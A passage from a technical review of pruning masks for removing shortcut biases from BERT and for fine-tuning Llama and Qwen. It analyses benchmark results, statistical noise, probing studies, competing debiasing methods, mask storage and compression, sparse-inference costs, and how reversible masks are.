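| Mask, hypothesis-only bias model | 82.87 | – | – | 64.26 | 79.03 | – | – | – |

The best mask raised BERT's HANS score from 61.97% to 68.69% but lowered its MNLI accuracy from 84.38% to 81.85%. The corresponding retrained network scored lower on both, with 67.06% on HANS and 81.02% on MNLI. With the small bias model, the mask and the retrained network did equally well on HANS, but the retrained network's MNLI accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

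These scores cover all of HANS, and half of its examples are entailments that BERT already gets right. An overall gain of 6.72 points therefore means that accuracy on the non-entailed half rose by 13.44 points, plus any loss on the entailed half. Meissner and colleagues do not report the halves separately. Sanh and colleagues retrained BERT with product of experts, and it averaged 68.75% over the two halves, almost exactly the mask's score, but lost 17 points on the entailments. The mask could have caused a similar loss without it showing in the overall score.

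The PAWS score barely changed, from 44.28% to 44.34%. Accuracy on the non-paraphrases rose by about five points, so it must have fallen on the true paraphrases. The masked network had become more likely to answer "not a paraphrase" in general, and it was still wrong on 71% of the pairs where overlap is misleading. Retraining did slightly worse on QQP and on both PAWS measures. Neither approach gave a usable result on QQP with the undertrained bias model.

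Masks did worst on fact verification. Retraining improved accuracy on FEVER Symmetric with both bias models and did not lower it on ordinary FEVER. The mask from the undertrained bias model gained 0.77 points on FEVER Symmetric but lost 1.12 on FEVER. The mask from the small bias model scored below the finetuned BERT on both tests, reaching 63.37% on FEVER Symmetric compared with BERT's 64.08%. Meissner and colleagues describe a slight debiasing effect on this task, but only the mask from the undertrained bias model showed one.

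### A mask trained without the debiasing loss

Searching for a mask removes weights and also trains on the data for another 12 epochs, and either could change a HANS score without any debiasing loss. Meissner and colleagues therefore ran a control with the same pruning settings and the ordinary loss. Its scores make it possible to split each mask's total change, in percentage points, into two steps:

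| Test and bias model | Mask search with the ordinary loss | Switching to the debiasing loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, undertrained | +2.19 | +4.53 | +6.72 |
| HANS, small | +2.19 | +3.70 | +5.89 |
| PAWS non-paraphrases, small | −6.99 | +12.18 | +5.19 |
| FEVER Symmetric, undertrained | −0.82 | +1.59 | +0.77 |
| FEVER Symmetric, small | −0.82 | +0.11 | −0.71 |

A control mask trained with an ordinary loss instead of a debiasing loss achieves about a third of the best mask's gain on HANS. On PAWS, the control made the network rely on overlap more than before. One would expect this, since an ordinary loss tends to keep the weights behind a shortcut that predicts the label, but the same reasoning applies to MNLI, where the control improved. Pruning alone therefore doesn't reliably weaken a shortcut, and the debiasing loss accounts for most of the benefit on HANS and all of it on PAWS.

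The control, which ran the search with the ordinary loss, also helps to explain the poor result on FEVER. It scored about one point lower on FEVER and 0.8 lower on FEVER Symmetric, a drop that retraining does not have to make up. On MNLI the control lost 1.23 points, roughly half of what the best mask lost.

The control cannot separate the effect of pruning from that of the extra training. That would require finetuning another BERT for 12 more epochs with all its weights in place. The control also does not show whether the number of removed weights matters or only the choice of weights, because the threshold rule does not fix the sparsity and the control and debiasing masks may differ in size. Comparisons with a random mask of the same size and an ordinary-loss mask with matched sparsity would have been useful.

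### The negation test

Both masks that improved BERT's accuracy on HANS lowered its accuracy on the negation set, from 78.47% to 75.58% and 73.95%. Retraining with the same bias models lowered it further, to 74.82% and 72.36%.

Meissner and colleagues then used a bias model that takes only the hypothesis as input, which Utama and colleagues had built for an earlier study. They switched to product of experts for this mask to stay close to that study. Accuracy on the negation set rose to 79.03%, 0.56 points above the finetuned BERT and 1.16 above the control. On HANS this mask scored 64.26%, practically the same as the control's 64.16%. Without the premise, the bias model cannot detect that the two sentences share words, so its loss does not push the search to remove an overlap shortcut.

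The improvement is tiny, though. Ravuru and Srivastava counted negation words in a sample of MNLI, using a similar word list. By their figures, about 9% of pairs have a negation word in the hypothesis and are not contradictions. The validation set has 9,815 pairs, so the negation set has at most about 900. A gain of 0.56 points is therefore at most five more correct answers.

Why the other masks made negation worse is less clear. The small bias model learned the negation shortcut, as Sanh and colleagues saw from its confident mistakes. Reweighting gives more influence to the examples the bias model gets wrong, so it should have helped.

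One possible reason is that every pair in the negation set is an entailment, so a network that always answers "entailment" would score 100%. Training against the overlap shortcut makes a network less likely to give that answer, and this alone could lower the score. Results on contradiction and neutral pairs that contain negation words would show whether it did.

Another is that the overlap shortcut had been helping on these pairs. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, analyses a simplified linear classifier in which the genuine evidence and every shortcut each have a strength $s$. The classifier is right on an example when the following margin is positive:

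$$m = s_{\text{genuine}} + \sum_{\text{helpful shortcuts}} s_j - \sum_{\text{misleading shortcuts}} s_j$$

Suppose the genuine evidence has strength 1.0, overlap 1.2 and negation 1.5. The effect of removing the overlap shortcut depends on the pair:

| Pair | Margin before | Margin without the overlap shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Not entailed, high overlap, no negation | 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 (wrong) | 1.0 (right) |
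| Entailed, high overlap, negation | 1.0 + 1.2 − 1.5 = 0.7 (right) | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |

The first pair is like those in HANS and the second like many in the negation set. Removing the overlap shortcut corrects the model's answer on the first pair but makes it wrong on the second, because overlap had been cancelling out the misleading negation word. Alavi proves that in this model the worst-off group never gets worse as training neutralises more shortcuts, although individual groups can. The proof covers linear classifiers trained on edited examples, and Alavi found the predicted pattern in deep networks for images. The same effect would produce Meissner and colleagues' combination of a better HANS score and a worse negation score, but nobody has checked whether it explains their result.

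### Where the removed weights are

The threshold rule can remove a different share of weights from each matrix, so Meissner and colleagues measured these shares for one of their masks. In each of BERT's 12 blocks, they looked at four attention matrices, which determine how information passes between words, and the two larger matrices that follow, which process each word separately.

The mask removed a larger share of weights in the early blocks than in the late ones, and a larger share in the attention matrices than in the other two. Meissner and colleagues suggest that attention may play an important part in encoding the shortcut. They also suggest that the search may remove more weights from the early blocks because the last blocks are highly specific to the task, so changing them would hurt accuracy more directly.

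A mask can remove a higher share of the attention weights but a larger number of feed-forward weights. In each layer of BERT-base, the two feed-forward matrices together have twice as many weights as the four attention matrices. Unless the mask removed attention weights at more than double the rate of feed-forward weights, most of the removed weights were outside attention.

The map shows only one mask, and there is no map of the ordinary-loss control mask to compare it with. If the control mask had the same pattern, the pattern would reflect how BERT responds to pruning and have little to do with shortcuts. Even a difference between the two maps would be only indirect evidence of where a shortcut is located.

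### How far the numbers can be trusted

Meissner and colleagues' table gives only averages over the five seeds, and HANS scores vary a great deal between training runs. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, finetuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classification layer's starting weights and the order of the examples. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed word-overlap pairs in HANS, and from 0% to 66% on the simple pairs that swap subject and object. The non-entailed overlap pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so the difference between the worst and best runs on them alone would change the total score by more than eight points, while the best mask gained 6.7.

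Averaging over five runs removes much of this noise, and other studies help estimate how much remains. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.3 points on HANS for the method that retrains BERT with a small bias model. For product of experts, Ravuru and Srivastava report 4.1 points over three seeds. If the 2022 networks varied by similar amounts, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.8 to 2.6 points. The best mask's gain over the finetuned BERT is probably real, but its 1.6-point lead over retraining and the control's 2.2-point gain may well be due to chance.

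Each mask starts from its own finetuned network, so reporting the change for each seed would have cancelled out much of the random variation between the base networks and made the existing five runs more informative.

The differences on FEVER Symmetric are smaller still. Each of the test's two versions has 712 pairs (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *DBR*), so the mask that scored 0.71 points below the finetuned BERT got about five more pairs wrong on average. That difference is too small to show that the mask made BERT more biased, but there is no sign that it helped.

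Meissner and colleagues do not give the overall share of weights that their masks removed. This makes the central assumption, that particular weights carry the shortcut, hard to assess. A mask that removes 1% of the weights and leaves the rest working would support it much better than one that removes half, so that the remaining weights must do the task in a new way. One of their arguments for masks is that a user could keep several with different strengths of correction, but they used a single pruning configuration throughout and did not test different strengths.

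Finally, they tested only BERT-base, and some later networks rely less on overlap. After ordinary finetuning, Ravuru and Srivastava's RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS, while their BERT scored 52.4%. Switching the pretrained network made more difference than any mask in the 2022 study. Debiasing with product of experts still raised RoBERTa's score by 3.5 points, so there was something left to correct, but a mask's benefit on BERT may not carry over to RoBERTa.

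### What debiasing losses do to the shortcut

A network that scores better on HANS gives different answers but may still have the shortcut, and several studies suggest that retrained networks often keep it.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested this with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a piece of information from a network's internal numbers. Their probe used the numbers that BERT passes to its classification layer to predict whether all the hypothesis words occurred in the premise. They measured how easily the probe learned this by how much BERT's numbers compress the answers. Sending 1,000 yes-or-no answers normally takes 1,000 bits, but with a compression of 2, sending them to someone who has BERT's numbers takes only 500.

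Compression was 1.9 for pretrained BERT, 3.2 after ordinary finetuning on MNLI, and between 3.6 and 4.9 for the networks retrained with debiasing losses. The network that did best on the non-entailed overlap pairs in HANS had a compression of 4.8. It scored 75.3% on those pairs, against 38.9% for ordinary finetuning. One of the debiasing losses multiplies each example's loss by $(1-b_c)^\gamma$. As Mendelson and Belinkov raised $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 to strengthen it, overlap became easier to read from the network.

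Other groups have found the same. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), every debiasing method except the paper's own made several shortcuts easier to extract from models trained on MNLI. Korakakis and his co-authors measured a compression of 2.9 for the overlap shortcut after ordinary finetuning and 3.9 after training with product of experts.

A network that has learned to discount overlap still needs to detect it, and Mendelson and Belinkov themselves say that easier extraction of this information is not necessarily bad. A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it to answer.

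Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, tested debiasing by looking at the model's answers. They built six artificial tasks with two shortcuts in each, then applied a debiasing loss against only one of the two. In one task, BERT saw a pair of sentences, such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness", and had to decide whether the words that differed were synonyms or antonyms. The first shortcut was a verb, with "like" marking one label and "love" the other. The second was whether the two sentences had the same opening phrase.

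They measured how often BERT's answer agreed with each shortcut, where 50% means no influence:

| Training | Agreement with the targeted shortcut | Agreement with the other shortcut | Accuracy without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 90.2% | 75.0% | 67.6% |
| Reweighting | 48.6% | 99.9% | 67.1% |
| Product of experts | 49.5% | 100.0% | 70.1% |

The losses removed the targeted shortcut's influence completely, but BERT then relied almost entirely on the other shortcut. Its ability to do the actual task barely changed. Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the second shortcut in all six tasks. Confidence regularisation, a loss that makes the network less sure of its answer where a shortcut is available, increased it in three. Ravichander and colleagues also tried tasks with only one shortcut. On the hardest, including one that needs common sense to work out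 what a pronoun refers to, BERT stayed near 50% even after the loss had removed the shortcut's influence.

These tasks are much tidier than MNLI, and the planted shortcuts are unusually clear. Even so, the results raise the possibility that Meissner and colleagues' networks switched from relying on overlap to relying on negation. The networks' negation scores fit that explanation as well as they fit Alavi's.

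None of these studies examined a pruned network, so how far their results apply to masks is partly guesswork. The masks use the same losses and bias models, and a loss that cannot detect a second shortcut does not push the search to remove it. Masks also cannot adjust the remaining weights to build up a missing ability. The probing results may not carry over, because retraining can preserve the information about overlap and change how the network uses it, whereas deleting weights may destroy that information. Running Mendelson and Belinkov's probe on a network with its mask on and off would test this directly.

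### A retraining method from 2025

The retrained networks that Meissner and colleagues matched were not especially strong by later standards. Korakakis and his co-authors developed a method called InterpoLL, which changes the network's internal representations of the training examples. A small bias model first sorts the training set. Examples it gets right form the majority, which a shortcut can probably solve, and those it gets wrong form the minority. For each majority example $i$, the method picks a random minority example $j$ with the same label and mixes their representations:

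$$z_i = (1-\lambda)\, f(x_i) + \lambda\, f(x_j)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of numbers that BERT computes for an example, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The classification layer receives $z_i$ in place of $f(x_i)$. If $x_i$ is an entailment with high overlap and $x_j$ is one with low overlap, the mixture is still an entailment, but overlap is a weaker clue to that label. Minority examples go through unchanged.

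The two studies used the same base network and the same kinds of test, each with five seeds. Both rows give accuracy before and after the correction:

| Method | MNLI | HANS | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask (undertrained bias model for MNLI, small for QQP) | 84.4 → 81.9 | 62.0 → 68.7 | 92.1 → 89.6 | 44.3 → 44.3 |
| InterpoLL | 84.9 → 84.6 | 62.4 → 75.6 | 90.2 → 89.8 | 33.8 → 56.9 |

InterpoLL gained about twice as much on HANS as the mask did and lost almost nothing on MNLI. On PAWS it gained 23 points, while the mask gained none. The PAWS baselines differ by ten points, which suggests that the two groups set up the test differently, so the changes are more comparable than the final scores. On FEVER Symmetric, InterpoLL gained 12.8 points, from 55.9% to 68.7%, but the baselines differ by 8 points and the studies may have used different versions of the test.

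The probe results also favour InterpoLL. Unlike product of experts, it did not make the shortcut easier to read, since compression for overlap was 2.7, compared with 2.9 for ordinary finetuning. That difference is within the spread between seeds, so there is no good evidence that InterpoLL removed the information either. Training took five hours, compared with four for ordinary finetuning and six for product of experts.

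Li and colleagues' method from the same year reached about the same HANS score as the best mask, 68.6%, with no loss on MNLI. It hides influential words in the input during training and penalises the network if its predictions change much. Retraining only the last layer has been less successful on this task. In Ravuru and Srivastava's experiments, it lowered BERT's MNLI accuracy by 3.4 points without improving robustness enough to compensate. Their largest gain on HANS, 12.6 points, came from a weighted form of product of experts.

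On accuracy alone, there is now little reason to choose the 2022 masks over retraining. Their remaining advantages are that a mask leaves the finetuned network unchanged and takes far less space than a second set of weights.

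## How much space a mask takes: measurements on BERT, Llama and Qwen

A mask needs one bit for each weight it covers. Training software normally stores a weight as a 32-bit number, so the mask takes 1/32 of the space, or about 3%. The matrices in BERT-base's encoder contain 84.9 million weights. They take up 340 MB, and a mask for them takes up 10.6 MB.

Meissner and colleagues list small storage size as an advantage of their masks but give no file size. Each of their masks takes up at most 10.6 MB, however many weights it removes. A retrained BERT takes up 438 MB, because retraining changes the word embeddings as well as the encoder.

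### Compressing a mask

A mask that removes few weights consists mostly of ones, so a compressor can shorten it. Suppose it removes a share $p$ of the weights, scattered at random. The shortest possible encoding then has an average length per weight equal to the entropy:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At 10% sparsity, the mask's entropy is 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits per entry, so compression reduces BERT's mask to 5.0 MB. At 50% sparsity, the entropy is 1 bit per entry, so compression doesn't make the mask smaller.

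Another option is to list the positions of the removed weights. Each position is a number up to 84.9 million, which takes 27 bits, so the list is shorter than the plain mask only if the mask removes fewer than one weight in 27 (3.7%). For BERT-base's encoder, the sizes are:

| Share of weights removed | Plain mask | List of positions | Entropy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.6 MB | 143 MB | 10.6 MB |
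| 10% | 10.6 MB | 28.7 MB | 5.0 MB |
| 1% | 10.6 MB | 2.9 MB | 0.86 MB |
| 0.1% | 10.6 MB | 0.29 MB | 0.12 MB |

Storing the distance from each removed weight to the next takes much less space. At 10% sparsity the average distance is 10, and four bits are enough for most distances. Fifteen of the sixteen four-bit codes can stand for distances of 1 to 15, and the last can mean "skip 15 weights". This list takes about 5.3 MB, close to the limit.

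Real masks remove weights unevenly, so they can be compressed slightly more. Meissner and colleagues' mask, for example, removed a larger share of the weights in the early blocks than in the late ones. If a mask removes 5% of one half of the encoder and 15% of the other, the limit falls from 5.0 to 4.8 MB.

### One BERT with several masks

In 2020, Zhao and colleagues measured how much space masks save on BERT when used in place of finetuning. They started from pretrained networks and trained a separate mask for each of eleven tasks, including sentiment classification, paraphrase detection, part-of-speech tagging and finding names in text. For BERT and RoBERTa, they masked the top ten of the twelve blocks. They also masked the new classification layer, which kept its random starting weights.

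With BERT, masking and finetuning differed by at most 0.7 points on any task, and each was ahead on some. RoBERTa did slightly worse with masks on all eleven tasks. Its largest loss was on RTE, a small natural language inference dataset, where it scored 69.2% with a mask and 78.2% with finetuning. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the small training set, about 2,500 examples, may partly explain this. With masks, DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, lost two points on a test of grammatical acceptability and 1.5 on choosing how a passage continues, but otherwise stayed within 0.7 points of finetuning.

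A single masked BERT takes 447 MB, slightly more than the 438 MB of a finetuned one, because it includes the whole pretrained network plus a 9 MB mask. Masking saves space when several models share the same pretrained weights. Four masked models take 474 MB, while four finetuned models take 1,752 MB. Zhao and colleagues used this saving to combine the answers of four models trained with different random seeds. On five tasks with public test sets, the four masked models made fewer errors than the four finetuned ones on three and more on two.

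Using a mask to remove a behaviour saves no space if someone needs only one corrected BERT and not the original, because the original weights and the mask together take 449 MB, more than a retrained model alone. Keeping the original and four different corrections would take 2,190 MB with retraining and about 480 MB with masks.

### Deletion Tuning on Llama and Qwen

The difference in size is much greater for large language models. Lu and colleagues tested Deletion Tuning on models with up to 30 billion weights. The method teaches a model a new task rather than removing a behaviour, but it produces the same kind of mask.

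The mask covers one matrix in each block, the gate projection. In Llama and Qwen models, the output of this matrix passes through a smooth function and is then multiplied, element by element, with the output of a second matrix. The gate therefore controls how strongly each intermediate signal continues through the block. In the 8-billion-weight Llama, the gate projections hold about 1.9 billion weights, or 23% of the total.

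The search begins with an importance measure called Wanda, which multiplies a weight's absolute value by the size of its input over a set of example prompts:

$$s_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ contains the values that input $j$ takes on those prompts. The least important 1/2048 of the weights get starting scores around −0.03 and the rest get scores around +0.03, both with a standard deviation of 0.01. This spread puts a few more scores below zero, so the mask initially removes about 0.18% of the gate weights. Training then adjusts the scores with the sharpened sigmoid. In most runs, a small extra term in the loss favours keeping large weights.

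In the 8-billion-weight Llama, the initial 0.18% is about 0.043% of all the model's weights, and the final mask removed 0.046%. Across six models trained with reinforcement learning, the final share ranged from 0.035% to 0.046%. The starting scores therefore appear to largely determine how many weights the method removes.

The choice of which weights to prune still matters. Lu and colleagues also pruned the models by the Wanda measure alone, at eight sparsity levels. Even at the best level, accuracy stayed within 2.4 points of the original model's, while trained masks raised it by up to 53.2 points.

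In the main experiments, the models sampled several answers to each maths problem, a program checked them, and training reinforced the correct ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent and file sizes in megabytes. Llama's accuracy is for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and Qwen's is an average over six maths tests.

| Model | Accuracy before | Full finetuning | LoRA, rank 1 | Mask | Full checkpoint | LoRA file | Mask file |
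|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 1.2 | 60.5 | 59.3 | 54.4 | 4,714 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3B | 53.5 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 81.5 | 12,256 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 8B | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.4 | 83.6 | 30,633 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen 0.5B | 10.4 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 17.6 | 1,885 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 37.7 | 44.4 | 43.6 | 42.0 | 11,772 | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 40.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 29,051 | 9.6 | 6.9 |
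| Qwen 14B | 44.4 | 54.9 | – | 55.4 | 56,343 | – | 11.4 |
| Qwen 30B | 49.4 | 58.4 | – | 58.5 | 116,471 | – | 29.6 |

Masks fell short of full finetuning on the four smallest models and matched it from 7 billion weights upwards. Lu and colleagues report that masks reached 90–99% of finetuning's accuracy on the smaller models, but this includes what the models could already do. On the 3-billion-weight Qwen, the mask improved accuracy by 4.3 points and finetuning by 6.6, so the mask achieved 64% of finetuning's improvement. The smallest Llama rose from 1% to 54%, but a model trained to follow instructions should not start at 1%, so much of the gain may come from learning to give answers in the format that the checking program accepts.

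The masks' leads on the larger models are too small to show that masking works better. On the 8-billion-weight Llama, the masked model solved only four more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems than the fully finetuned one. Lu and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint using the same problems they report scores on, which slightly inflates every score. Rank-1 LoRA and training a random 0.05% of the weights also came within half a point of full finetuning on this model, so the task does not require large changes to the weights.

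Masks also did about as well as full finetuning with other kinds of training. When Lu and colleagues finetuned the 3-billion-weight Llama on example answers, the mask scored 22.3% on a broad knowledge test and full finetuning scored 21.2%. Both scored 11.4% on a hard reasoning test. They also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen to imitate a copy of itself that was given a reference answer. The mask scored 69.1% on using software tools, compared with 68.0% for full finetuning, and 70.6% on science questions, compared with 71.2%.

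### How far the Deletion Tuning masks compress

The mask for the 8-billion-weight Llama would take 224 MB at one bit per weight. Lu and colleagues compressed it to 8.4 MB with zstd, a general-purpose compression program. The entropy limit for the same number of randomly scattered zeros is about 4.6 MB, so an encoding designed for such masks could nearly halve the file.

This model's full checkpoint is about 3,600 times as large as the mask if each weight is stored in 32 bits, the precision Lu and colleagues used for training. At 16 bits, a common format for running such models, the ratio would be about 1,800.

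The precision matters more for the comparison with LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. At rank 1, these are a single column and row, so an update to an $m \times n$ matrix takes $m+n$ numbers. Lu and colleagues describe their masks as smaller than rank-1 LoRA at every model size, but they store LoRA's numbers at 32 bits. At 16 bits, LoRA would take 5.0 MB on the 8-billion-weight Llama and 4.8 MB on the 7-billion-weight Qwen, less than the masks' 8.4 and 6.9 MB. The masks would still be smaller on the 1-billion-weight Llama and the two smaller Qwen models. LoRA and masks therefore take roughly the same space, and both are much smaller than a full checkpoint.

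Some masks are larger. Those for tool use and science questions took 27.1 and 47.1 MB on a Qwen model the same size as the one with the 6.9 MB mask. They probably remove many more weights, since the reported figure of under 0.05% covers only the reinforcement-learning runs.

### Earlier abilities

Training on a new task often makes a model worse at things it could already do. Lu and colleagues measured this while training the three Llama models on GSM8K, using six tests of other abilities such as general knowledge, following instructions and writing code. With a mask, average accuracy stayed within one point of the original model's throughout training. Full finetuning ended 1.3 to 3.1 points below the original, and LoRA and the random sparse method lost up to 5.4 points.

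The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far each method moved the model's output probabilities on the new task, and is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. It stayed at or below 0.05 with masks, while full finetuning reached 1.0 on the smallest Llama and 1.5 on the largest. Earlier research had found that this divergence predicts how much a model forgets.

The random sparse method changed about as many weights as the mask removed but caused more forgetting, so the number of changed weights does not explain the difference. Lu and colleagues conclude that deletion itself protects earlier abilities. However, training selects which weights the mask removes, while the sparse method picks its weights at random, and this could also explain the difference. A test that allowed new values at the mask's positions would separate the two explanations.

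For a mask that removes a behaviour, preserving the model's other abilities would matter at least as much as keeping the file small. The BERT masks lowered scores on their own tasks by one to three points, but nobody has measured their effect on other abilities. The Llama result suggests that a small, well-chosen set of deletions can leave other abilities largely intact, although those masks were trained to improve answers rather than to suppress an established behaviour.

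### A mask stored as ordinary booleans

Common numerical software stores a true-or-false value in a whole byte, not a single bit, so an unpacked mask is eight times as large as it needs to be. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, used these unpacked masks to stop models from following harmful instructions. Each mask took 6.5 GB on an 8-billion-weight model, and several at once exhausted the computer's main memory, so they stopped building masks they did not need.

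Packing eight entries into each byte would have reduced a mask to about 0.8 GB. These masks select 4% of each matrix, which gives an entropy of 0.24 bits per weight, so good compression could have reduced each one further, to about 0.2 GB. Lu and colleagues used the numerical library NumPy for packing, which takes a single command. A program has to unpack the mask before applying it, but can do so one matrix at a time.

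### Why scattered zeros save neither memory nor time

A masked network is as large as the original when it runs, even if the mask file is small, because the processor still has to load the zeros and multiply by them. Sanh and colleagues saw no significant gain in speed from their very sparse networks in ordinary software. Lagunas, Charlaix and colleagues (2021), in *Block Pruning For Faster Transformers*, removed 94% of BERT's encoder weights individually and found the same. They explain that processors load memory in long contiguous stretches and multiply matrices in large blocks, typically 128 by 64, so they cannot skip isolated zeros.

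Saving memory requires a format that leaves out the zeros and records where the remaining weights belong. Macko and Boža (2025), in *MACKO*, compare the sizes of such formats with an ordinary matrix. If a share $d$ of the weights remains and each takes $b$ bits, the relative sizes are approximately

$$\text{bitmask: } d+\frac{1}{b}, \qquad \text{16-bit positions: } d\cdot\frac{16+b}{b}$$

With 16-bit weights and 10% sparsity, the bitmask format takes 96% of the original space and the list of positions takes 180%. At 50% sparsity, they take 56% and 100%. Below 6.25% sparsity, even the bitmask format is larger than the ordinary matrix. The Deletion Tuning masks for maths remove less than 0.05% of the weights, so any of these formats would increase the memory those models need.

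Macko and Boža's own format stores each remaining weight with a four-bit distance from the previous one. Each remaining weight therefore takes 20 bits instead of 16, so the format saves space only when more than about 20% of the weights are removed. They tested it on a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, using a program written for the graphics processor (GPU). With 20% of the weights removed, the model took 13.77 GB instead of 13.59 GB and ran at the same speed. With 50% removed, it took 8.87 GB and generated 99 tokens (word pieces) per second instead of 67. Generating text one token at a time mostly involves reading weights from memory, so a smaller format can also be faster.

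Scattered zeros are also hard to exploit on data-centre GPUs, because their fastest matrix-multiplication units can skip zeros only in a fixed pattern of two in every four consecutive weights. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models*, found that at 50% scattered sparsity, every earlier sparse program they tested on such a GPU was slower than ordinary dense multiplication. Their own program rearranges most of the weights into the fixed pattern and handles the rest separately. It was faster than dense multiplication when generating text but slower when reading a long prompt, and it cut peak memory by about 21% on a 30-billion-weight model.

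Choosing weights to fit the pattern from the start avoids the rearrangement but harms the model more. Lu, Wang and their co-authors measured this with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 5.47 for an unpruned 7-billion-weight Llama, 7.79 after removing half the weights from any position, and 11.6 after removing half in the fixed pattern.

### What structured masks change

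A structured mask needs far fewer bits. BERT-base's encoder has 82,944 blocks of 32 by 32 weights, and a mask over them takes about 10 kilobytes. A mask over its 144 attention heads and 36,864 feed-forward neurons would take less than 5 kilobytes.

Removing whole neurons or heads can save memory and time. According to *MultiPruner* (2025), one can extract a smaller version of the network and run it with the same software as the original. Removing square blocks does not always help as much. Lagunas and colleagues could speed up the attention part of BERT only where the mask had removed every block in a head. In their best-known result, they removed square blocks from the attention matrices and whole neurons elsewhere. This made a question-answering BERT 2.4 times as fast and 74% smaller, but lowered its F1 score by about one point.

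Meissner and colleagues suggest using structured masks to make debiased networks faster, but Lagunas and colleagues' 2021 result is not a reliable guide to what such masks would achieve. Lagunas and colleagues trained the remaining weights while pruning, for 20 epochs instead of the usual two, and used an unpruned network as a teacher. With frozen weights, the rest of the network could not adjust to losing a neuron or head. A structured mask would also remove every weight in a group together, including any the task needs.

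## What returns when the mask is switched off

An operator can undo a mask at any time, because the computer stores the weights $W$ and the mask $M$ separately. Setting every entry of $M$ to 1 switches the mask off. Multiplying a number by 1 changes none of its bits, so this restores the exact weights the network had before the mask search. Without their masks, the BERT networks that Meissner and colleagues corrected regain both the MNLI accuracy they had lost and the overlap shortcut.

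### Conditions for an exact return

Switching the mask off, by setting every entry to one, restores the exact finetuned network only if the search changed nothing except the mask. Ordinary movement pruning also changes the weights, so the resulting network may behave differently from both the finetuned network and the pruned one.

Training the output layer alongside the mask causes a similar problem. The layer adapts to the masked network, so when the mask is switched off, it receives inputs it was not fitted to. Meissner and colleagues avoid this by freezing the classification layer. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, also do not mask the output layer, the embeddings, the bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its outputs) or the normalisation parameters.

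Switching off the mask may not restore the original network if it uses batch normalisation, as many image networks do. Batch normalisation stores running averages and updates them whenever data pass through the network in training mode, even if every weight is frozen. Anyone who searches for a mask on such a network has to block these updates or save the old averages. BERT does not have this problem because it uses layer normalisation, which computes its averages afresh for each input.

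Keeping two versions of these small parts takes little storage. BERT-base's encoder has about 120,000 bias and normalisation parameters, and a classification layer for three labels has 2,307, so a second set adds about half a megabyte.

The costliest mistake is to write the zeros into the only copy of the weights. The mask then records where the values stood but not what they were. It does not even add much information, since trained weights are almost never exactly zero and the zeros in the file mark the positions by themselves. To make the deletion reversible, someone has to save the removed values first, at four bytes each:

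| Network | Share of weights removed | Space for the removed values |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base encoder | 1% | 3.4 MB |
| BERT-base encoder | 10% | 34 MB |
| BERT-base encoder | 50% | 170 MB |
| 8-billion-weight Llama with a Deletion Tuning mask | 0.046% | 15 MB |

At 10% sparsity, the values take about three times as much space as a plain mask, but a tenth as much as a second encoder.

### Switching between requests

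Because the mask is separate, an operator can decide for each request whether to use it. This is useful because a system should ignore gender when the input is about an occupation such as nurse or CEO, but may need it to answer correctly about pregnancy (Hauzenberger, Masoudian and colleagues, 2022, *Modular and On-demand Bias Mitigation with Attribute-Removal Subnetworks*).

Applying a mask to BERT's encoder takes 85 million multiplications, about as many as the encoder's matrices need to process one token. For a request of 50 tokens or more, this adds little work. The difficulty is that servers usually process many requests together with one set of weights, and requests with different masks need different weights. Keeping a ready-made masked encoder in memory for each mask solves this but takes 340 MB per mask. Another way is to split the calculation:

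$$(W \odot M)\,x = Wx - \bigl(W \odot (1-M)\bigr)\,x$$

All requests share the first product. The second uses only the removed weights, and the server computes it only for requests that use the mask. This works well if the mask removes very few weights, but at 10% sparsity, their scattered positions make the second product slow on ordinary hardware.

Using the mask selectively also requires a rule for which requests get it. Meissner and colleagues suggest applying masks conditionally but do not test such a rule. For the overlap shortcut, an ideal rule would apply the mask only to sentence pairs where overlap misleads the model. Recognising those pairs is a large part of the inference task, so the rule would be about as hard to build as a better classifier. The choice is easier when it depends on something known in advance, such as the topic or the customer.

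A mask is either on or off, so an operator who wants several strengths of correction has to store several masks. *Effective Controllable Bias Mitigation for Classification and Retrieval using Gate Adapters* (2024), which introduced ConGater, criticises this kind of arrangement as too burdensome in practice. ConGater adds small trainable gates to the network, with a setting that moves the model gradually from its original state to a fully debiased one. A comparable setting for a mask would multiply the removed weights by a number $a$ between 0 and 1 instead of deleting them. Setting $a=1$ would restore the original network, and $a=0$ would apply the full mask. It is unknown whether the behaviour would fade smoothly in between, because the mask search never trains the network at intermediate values.

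### Two masks at once

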